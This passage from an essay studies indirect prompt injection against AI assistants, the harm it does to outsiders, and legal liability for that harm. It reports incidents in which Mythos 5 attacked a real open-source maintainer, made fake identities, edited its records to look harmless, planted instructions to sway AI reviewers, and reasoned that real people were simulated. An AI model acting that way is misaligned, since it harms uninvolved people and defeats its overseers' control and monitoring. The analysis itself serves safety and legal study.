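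The distinction between instructed and uninstructed acts favours outsiders. Planted text comes from nobody Claude works for, so an act that follows it counts as uninstructed, even if the text looks like an instruction to the model at the time. The distinction between direct and indirect harm works against outsiders, because a fraudulent link hurts its reader only when a criminal uses the details the reader types in. One reason to be lenient about indirect harm is that a helper can't foresee everything other people will do with ordinary help. That reason is weaker when an instruction to slip in a link appears in a stranger's document, because the instruction is itself a warning.

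### OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, likewise gives no authority to quoted text or tool output. It also calls for models to control the side effects of their actions. This rule can protect outsiders without mentioning them. For example, an assistant assigned to fix one bug should not change a shared file that other projects use.

Whether something is a side effect depends on whose purpose the model is serving. A fraudulent link in a summary is an unwanted addition to what the user requested, but it is what the attacker wants. The rule about side effects therefore protects people only while the model correctly identifies whose request it is working on, which a hijacked model fails to do.

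In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

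The rule that a model may give up on a hard task could matter a good deal to people who have nothing to do with the task, because the model has less reason to use them to get it done.

### Two reasons to refuse a planted instruction

In the oven example, the retailer's assistant had two reasons not to add the planted address for registering the guarantee. Nobody entitled to direct the assistant had told it to add the address, and doing so could hurt a customer. The assistant would have little need for the second reason if the first always kept it from following planted instructions.

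The authority rule doesn't always work, because the model has to judge where text came from and attackers try to mislead it. In Reflection's tests, for example, the planted messages were written as if they came from the user. Sometimes even a model with perfect judgment would get the source wrong. The "Summarize with AI" buttons put a company's words in the user's input box, and Lee and colleagues altered the patient's message before it reached the chatbot. A model that followed the authority rule exactly would have treated those words as the user's.

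Suppose the assistant has made this mistake and believes the sales clerk wants the address added. Under Anthropic's rules, a principal's request still does not justify serious harm to someone else, so the assistant can consider what the address would do to the person who receives it. Disguising the source of an instruction does not make the act any safer, so the attacker must also hide the harm to get past both checks.

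How much this helps depends on whether the two checks fail together:

share of attacks that get through = share that pass the authority check × share of those that also pass the harm check

If 1% of attacks pass the authority check and the harm check misses 30% of those, 0.3% get through, which is a large improvement. But if the harm check misses 90% of them because the same trick works on both checks, 0.9% get through and the second check adds little.

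A check for harm cannot replace the rule about authority, because it would miss cases that the rule covers. The hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz hurt nobody, and a planted note describing a payroll company as trustworthy does too little damage in any one answer for a model to detect.

Attackers could also exploit an assistant's concern about harm, for example by planting text which claims that somebody will be hurt unless the assistant sends a message at once. A sensible safeguard is to let possible harm stop an action but never authorise one. Askell and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude should be warier of unverified text claiming to come from an operator when the text asks for unusual behaviour than when it asks for more caution. Attackers could still use false alarms to stop an assistant from working. That would mostly inconvenience its owner, but it could also hurt outsiders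 if the assistant's job was to send appointment reminders to patients.

### A link, a code change and a message

The link is the hardest of the three for the model to judge. The retailer's assistant can't tell whether the guarantee page is genuine, and opening it might not help, since a fraudulent page can look exactly like a real one. If the assistant thinks the clerk asked for the link, it has no strong reason to refuse, and a shop could not use an assistant that refused every unfamiliar link.

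The assistant can still be honest about what it knows. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and not to sound more confident than it is. The assistant could say in one sentence that the address appears only in the supplier's sheet and that it has not confirmed the address, which gives the clerk something to check. The clerk might delete that sentence before forwarding the summary, and then the customer loses the benefit.

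A model asked to change code may recognise a danger to users without knowing anything about them. Nobody could have listed the people who would install Cline on the morning of 17 February, but the unauthorised release contained a visible instruction to install a second program that Cline didn't need. A model asked to add that line could see that it would put unrelated software on every user's machine, and could ask why.

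That check would not have helped at the start of the attack, when the bot only had to run a stranger's program. To refuse on grounds of harm, the bot would have had to infer that running unknown code on a project's machines endangers everyone who relies on the project.

The duty of honesty applies most directly when a model sends a message to someone it doesn't work for. For example, a surveyor's hijacked assistant might put false bank details on a client's invoice. If the assistant knows the details are false, it must not send them, no matter who asked. If it doesn't know, sending them is an honest mistake, which the duty of honesty doesn't forbid. But the assistant may have last month's invoice with a different account number, and it could check with the surveyor by asking one question before sending the new one.

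The drafts in the Morris II experiment should have been easier to judge, because a model needs no outside facts to see that a payroll contact's phone number doesn't belong in an unrelated reply. In general, checking for harm works better when the harm is visible in the text or the action itself than when it depends on facts the model can't look up.

### Three objections

A successful hijack may disable both safeguards, because the same model judges who sent an instruction and whom it might hurt. Planted text can mislead it about both, for instance by claiming that the recipient has agreed or that the situation is a test.

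A model can also form such a belief without any attacker. Anthropic reported in September 2026 on four security exercises in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left one open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. It then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

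Anthropic then tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Newer monitors that can block a model while it works caught such behaviour reliably. This suggests a partial reply to the objection. The owner can have something other than the working model make the second judgement, by examining the action without assuming that the model's explanation is true. Ordinary limits on what the assistant can access also help, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

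Another objection is that an assistant rarely knows who its output will reach. That is true, but it often knows what kind of channel it is using. A public software package can reach anybody, and an email to an unfamiliar address probably goes to someone outside the company. The assistant can take care on that basis, as a driver slows down near a school without knowing any of the pupils. This answer is weaker for forwarded text. The retailer's assistant wrote its summary for a clerk and had no sign that a customer would read it. At most, it could write every summary as though someone else might read it and record where each link came from.

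The third objection is that an assistant that checks everything would be useless. Anthropic shares this worry. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, and their list of faults includes needless warnings, refusals over unlikely harms, and more questions than a simple task requires.

An assistant can avoid most of this burden by checking in proportion to what could go wrong. Suppose it sends 100 messages a week, and four contain new bank details or an unfamiliar link for someone outside the company. Asking about those four would take little effort. Checking only these categories would miss other harmful messages, such as bad medical advice in plain words, so an owner would have to choose categories that fit the assistant's work.

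### A model that attacked strangers without being hijacked

These replies assume that a model which recognises harm to outsiders will hold back. An exercise in July 2026 gave reason to doubt this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models the security challenge of finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

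In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the challenge. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions for other AI systems to pick up, so the model itself was attempting an indirect prompt injection.

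The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, then worked with GitHub to remove what the model had left behind and notify the people the model had dealt with. But AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Nobody had hijacked Mythos 5. AISI set its task and was entitled to do so, so the model could not have refused it as an outsider's instruction. The maintainer's safety depended on the model keeping to its task, being honest with strangers and caring whether it hurt them. AISI had not told the model to leave outsiders alone, and until then it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well needed that instruction.

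Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, but the conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. Some runs also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible within the rules. A model that followed Microsoft's draft code would have given up at that point. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains what happened, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

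XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings on the other eight runs. In five of them, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to sway the reviewer.

### What happened when researchers told the model the truth

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might therefore have cared about outsiders but failed to recognise that these people were outsiders. AISI (2026) set out to test this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

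During a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the record from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so that nothing it did could affect anyone. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether the attack was within the limits of the task.

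Once about four of the additions were in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it still attacked the maintainer or prepared to in every run.

When the researchers then added a section that expressly forbade the attack, Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. The ban thus had far more effect than evidence that someone would be hurt. This weakens the case for relying on concern about harm as a backup, because the backup is meant for cases where no one has given the model a correct instruction, and in those cases Mythos 5 ignored harm that it could describe when asked. Three failures in 25 is also a lot for an explicit prohibition, although the researchers point out that an owner would normally put a ban in the main instructions and not in a summary.

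Anthropic found something similar when it replayed its own Mythos 5 incident. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, though in these replays it did stop when the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Lack of permission seems to influence these models more than harm to a stranger.

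Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

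In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged plainly invalid, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of guidance for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The model also used the rule that should have protected the maintainer to justify attacking, by arguing that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one.

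Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They stress that their evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They also had to rely on what models wrote about their own thinking, which may be inaccurate.

If this is right, a rule that tells a model to care about outsiders has a serious weakness, because the model can decide they don't exist. This could also happen in ordinary use. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that its models thought they were in a simulation. A stronger rule would have the model treat people as real unless its owner had specifically said otherwise.

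In the replays, models that did not continue the attack typically left in place what the earlier run had done to the maintainer. A person in the same position would be expected to at least withdraw the malicious code and warn someone.

### Whether newer models do better

AISI also wrote 100 new scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Each gave the model a simulated security challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

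| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
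| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it found no workable way to attack. A more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently when the results are real.

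Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Anthropic thinks training may be part of the reason, having found that adding more exercises in good behaviour to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious, because the newer models were also much better at recognising when they were being tested, and a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well that it would lack in ordinary work. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

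The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's own replica of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two models scored 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. Both sets of results show progress, but the remaining danger looks much greater in Anthropic's.

A buyer could not have predicted from Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection how it would treat people it does not work for. When the model set its record on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark in June, Anthropic judged its general behaviour to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Yet among the eight models in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 was the most prone to attack people who had no part in its task.

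All these tests involved security challenges, where the model's job was to attack something. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of task, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An assistant that answers a shop's email has little reason to create fake identities. It may still share the fault of putting its task ahead of people it does not work for, but no experiment has yet tested that in a hijacked assistant.

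An express ban cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 runs in 25 to three, so owners have good reason to tell an assistant whom it must leave alone and what it must never send to strangers. But no owner can list every outsider in advance, and three runs in 25 is still too many to ignore. In addition to better instructions, AISI now requires a specific justification before a test may use the internet, and it is introducing monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen.

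## Who is liable when someone relies on a hijacked assistant

An AI model has no legal duties, even if its developer gives it rules to follow. It is not a legal person and owns nothing, so nobody can sue it. Someone harmed by a hijacked assistant has to bring a claim against the attacker, the owner or the developer.

The attacker is the obvious party to sue, but the victim often can't find them. For example, nobody has publicly identified who released the unauthorised version of Cline. Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memory are easier to find because they want customers to know their names. In most other cases, the victim's best hope of compensation is from the owner or the developer.

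### How a negligence claim works

In countries whose law descends from England's, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. The claimant must also show that the defendant breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

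In the case of the kitchen retailer's customer who typed card details into the false guarantee page, the attack's success doesn't prove that the retailer was careless, since no known method stops every injection. But the risk is well known, and a court could ask why the retailer let links from a supplier's document through without checking where they led.

Causation may be harder to prove. If the customer argues that the retailer should have warned its clerk about hijacking, the retailer could reply that a warning would have made no difference. In the HAT-Lab experiment, people who received a notice at the start still missed more than nine attacks in ten.

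### Careless words and unknown readers

Courts are more cautious when careless words cause only financial loss, because a statement can reach any number of people. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference but disclaimed responsibility for it. The client then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a speaker who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it. Heller had refused that responsibility, so the agency lost the case.

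*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited who can claim. Caparo had bought shares in a company and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that it said showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help investors decide what to buy. A speaker generally owes a duty only if they know that the statement will reach a particular person or identifiable group, who will probably rely on it for a particular kind of decision.

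American law has a similar limit in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's business dealings is liable for financial loss only to the people it meant to guide, or to a limited group that it knew the recipient meant to guide. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the business had in mind.

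These rules exclude many outsiders, but not all. The oven customer never chose the retailer's assistant, but the clerk sent the email to answer that customer's question, so the shop knew who would read it. If the customer forwards the email to a neighbour with the same oven, the neighbour is in a weaker position, because the shop has never heard of them. Visitors to a price-comparison site that copied the link are in an even weaker position. The model's developer doesn't know any of these people.

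### Moffatt v Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how the rule works when a chatbot makes the statement. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada would not pay.

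Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers said the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

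Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The decision seems to contain two ten-dollar arithmetic errors, since the prices it lists give damages of 670.88.

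The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited weight because it comes from a small-claims body. In an email to a lawyers' discussion list, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, but expected many similar cases to follow.

### If an attacker had planted the advice

Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt, a customer, a wrong answer, though nobody had hijacked it. If planted text had caused the same answer, Moffatt would still have reasonably believed the airline's website and lost the same money.

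The argument about carelessness would be different after an attack. Air Canada had published two contradictory statements, which a routine check would have found. The tribunal would instead have to ask what precautions an airline should take against planted text, and whether a chatbot that answers fare questions needed to read anything from outside the company. An airline that had restricted its chatbot sensibly might win.

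The airline could also argue that the attacker's deliberate act caused the loss, not the airline's own carelessness. Courts often accept that a stranger's crime breaks the link between carelessness and harm. They are less willing to accept this when the defendant neglected a precaution meant to prevent that kind of crime, such as a safeguard against prompt injection.

A 2026 German ruling raises the question of whose words a hijacked assistant produces. A Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own statements (Landgericht München I, 26 O 869/26, as identified in London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*). According to the law-firm article *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the court's reasons included that the summary contained statements found nowhere in the search results and that only Google could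 influence what its AI produced. Google pointed out that it warns users about errors, but the court did not accept this as a defence, according to RIMPA (2026), a records-management association. The court ordered Google to remove the content and pay much of the legal costs.

The second reason is weaker after a hijacking, because someone other than Google has influenced the output. A court could answer that the owner still decides what the assistant reads and how its answers appear. But neither the Munich case nor Moffatt's involved injected instructions, and no reported judgment appears to have decided who pays for harm caused by such instructions.

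### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In a negligence case, the attacker's involvement gives the defendant extra arguments. Most of them don't apply under strict liability, where the claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU has applied strict liability to defective products since the 1980s, though lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

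The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, settles that point by listing software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Assistants already on the market stay under the old rules unless an update changes them so much that they count as new products.

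The directive opens with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret it. There, the European Parliament and Council (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) state that software is a product even if customers use it only online, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. They also state that information is not a product, which could matter a great deal for chatbots.

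A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety, and a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective. Listing every possible danger in a warning does not make an unsafe product safe.

A developer might argue that the public cannot expect immunity from prompt injection, since no assistant has it. The claimant could reply that the test is what people are entitled to expect, whatever the industry has achieved. In Gray Swan's contest, some models resisted attacks far better than others, which might help a claimant suing the developer of a weaker model. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

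Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for indirect prompt injection, which researchers described in 2023, though a developer might try it for an entirely new attack technique. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software they control or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe.

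If a defective product and the act of an attacker or other third party together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability, which closely matches a hijacking. A court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for instance by neglecting to install a security update. Contract terms cannot exclude or limit liability to the victim, so a notice like Heller's would not protect the manufacturer.

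Planted text may survive only in the owner's records, which an outsider cannot see. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, so the claimant would not have to explain the inner workings of a language model to win.

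**Losses.** The directive protects only natural persons, so a company cannot claim. It also limits the kinds of damage that count:

| Loss | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property used privately, or for both private life and work | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Destruction or corruption of data used only privately | Yes |
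| Destruction or corruption of data used for work, even partly | No |
| Money lost without any of the damage above | No |
| A leak of private information | No, though data protection law may apply |

Financial losses that follow from damage on the list do count, such as wages lost through an injury.

### How far member states have got

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken earlier steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

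Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed a law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria put out a draft for comment, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

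National laws may also differ in ways that affect AI cases. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not let manufacturers plead that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also propose to make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions about complex products, and the courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### A patient injured by manipulated advice

If a patient takes an unsuitable drug because a manipulated chatbot recommended it, the strict limits on liability for careless statements are less of an obstacle, because they concern financial loss. Section 311 of the same American Restatement covers physical harm from careless information, including harm to other people whom the speaker should expect the advice to endanger. The patient must still prove that the owner or developer was careless and that the chatbot's answer caused the injury, even if a doctor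 wrote the prescription. If a malicious browser extension had rewritten the patient's messages, the developer could argue that the fault lay outside its product.

The Product Liability Directive also covers injury, but the patient must overcome the rule that information is not a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only the medium. The reader could still try other claims, such as one based on fault.

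A developer would compare its chatbot to the newspaper. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a printed newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, while a chatbot's software produces the advice. The patient could argue that the defect is the software's tendency to obey planted text, which is a security weakness whatever the text is about. The attack may therefore help the patient's case. An ordinary wrong answer looks much like the horseradish column, but a hijacked one lets the patient point to a vulnerability, and the attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The court decided the horseradish case under the old directive, and judges will have to work out how the ruling applies to chatbots.

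### A developer whose work machine was altered

A developer who installed the unauthorised version of Cline would have unusually good evidence of carelessness, because Cline left a researcher's warnings unanswered for weeks and then deleted the wrong token. Their loss would be the weaker part of the claim. Most users probably lost only the time they spent finding and removing a program they had not asked for. A court might treat that loss as purely financial, and few people would sue over an hour's work. Open-source licences also usually disclaim liability, though how far a disclaimer protects a careless publisher varies by country.

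The revised directive came too late to cover the February 2026 release, and might not have helped much anyway. It excludes damage to a computer used only for work, and the employer cannot claim because it is a company. A freelancer who also has a work laptop for personal use could claim for damage to the laptop, but not for lost files that were even partly for work. It is also doubtful whether installing an unwanted program counts as damaging a computer.

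Cline could also argue that it did not place version 2.3.0 on the market, because a thief published it. A manufacturer that proves this is not liable. Under the recitals, this defence covers a product that somebody else caused to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. The developer could answer that Cline's weak security let the thief publish an update under Cline's name. But the directive treats an update as within the manufacturer's control mainly when the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to it. Cline's defence seems stronger to me, though the developer could cite Cline's continuing ability to supply updates.

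The hijacked bot would play little part in such a claim, because Cline never supplied it to users. The product in dispute would be the coding tool.

### A person who lost money through a phishing link

If someone follows a phishing link in ChatGPT's summary of a web page and loses £2,000 from a bank account, the Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss because it is purely financial, even if the assistant was defective. If the link had instead led to a program that destroyed the person's family photographs, the Directive could cover that loss, unless a backup existed.

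The user's best argument outside the directive is probably the one that worked for Moffatt, that a company offering a service owes its customers reasonable care over what its chatbot tells them. Permiso's report to OpenAI in spring 2026 would help show that OpenAI knew about the danger. OpenAI could answer that Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares, whereas a ChatGPT summary describes someone else's web page. That answer is less convincing when the planted text appears as a notice about the user's ChatGPT account.

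A friend who receives the summary by email and clicks the same link has a much weaker case. OpenAI has no dealings with the friend over that summary and doesn't know that the friend will read it or what decision it will influence, so the claim would probably fail under *Caparo*. Section 552 raises a further difficulty because it concerns guidance for business transactions, and the friend was only trying to protect an account.

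### Open-source developers and strict liability

A common objection to strict liability for software is that it would overburden open-source developers. Volunteers who give code away earn nothing from it and cannot control who uses it, so many might stop publishing if they had to pay for every defect. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this argument and exempted free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid hampering innovation or research.

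The victim may still have a claim against a manufacturer that builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product, because the manufacturer is liable for defects in that code. This puts the cost on a business that can test the code, buy insurance and raise its prices. Someone who installs the volunteer's program directly has no such claim, and would have to prove negligence if a hijacked bot had corrupted the program.

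Software can count as commercial even if it is free, so Cline could not rely on the exemption simply because its tool was open source. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and builds software, thinks a free tool offered on a company's website would probably fall outside the exemption, but is unsure. Small software firms get more limited help. A manufacturer that uses their code can agree not to recover the cost of a claim from them, but the victim can still sue them.

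### Pressure for further rules

Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect of the new rules to become clear only with the first judgments, because the courts will have to decide when a software fault justifies compensation. Some lawmakers do not want to leave this to the courts. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive may not cover harm during testing, because it does not apply to a model that has not yet reached the market or entered service.

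By late October 2026, AI liability rules had divided the centrist parties in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green member who supports such rules compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which nobody would excuse for being innovative.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse or that carry out attacks. If the law covered users, a shop with a hijacked assistant might be a defendant as well as a victim, depending on how much care the law expected of it.
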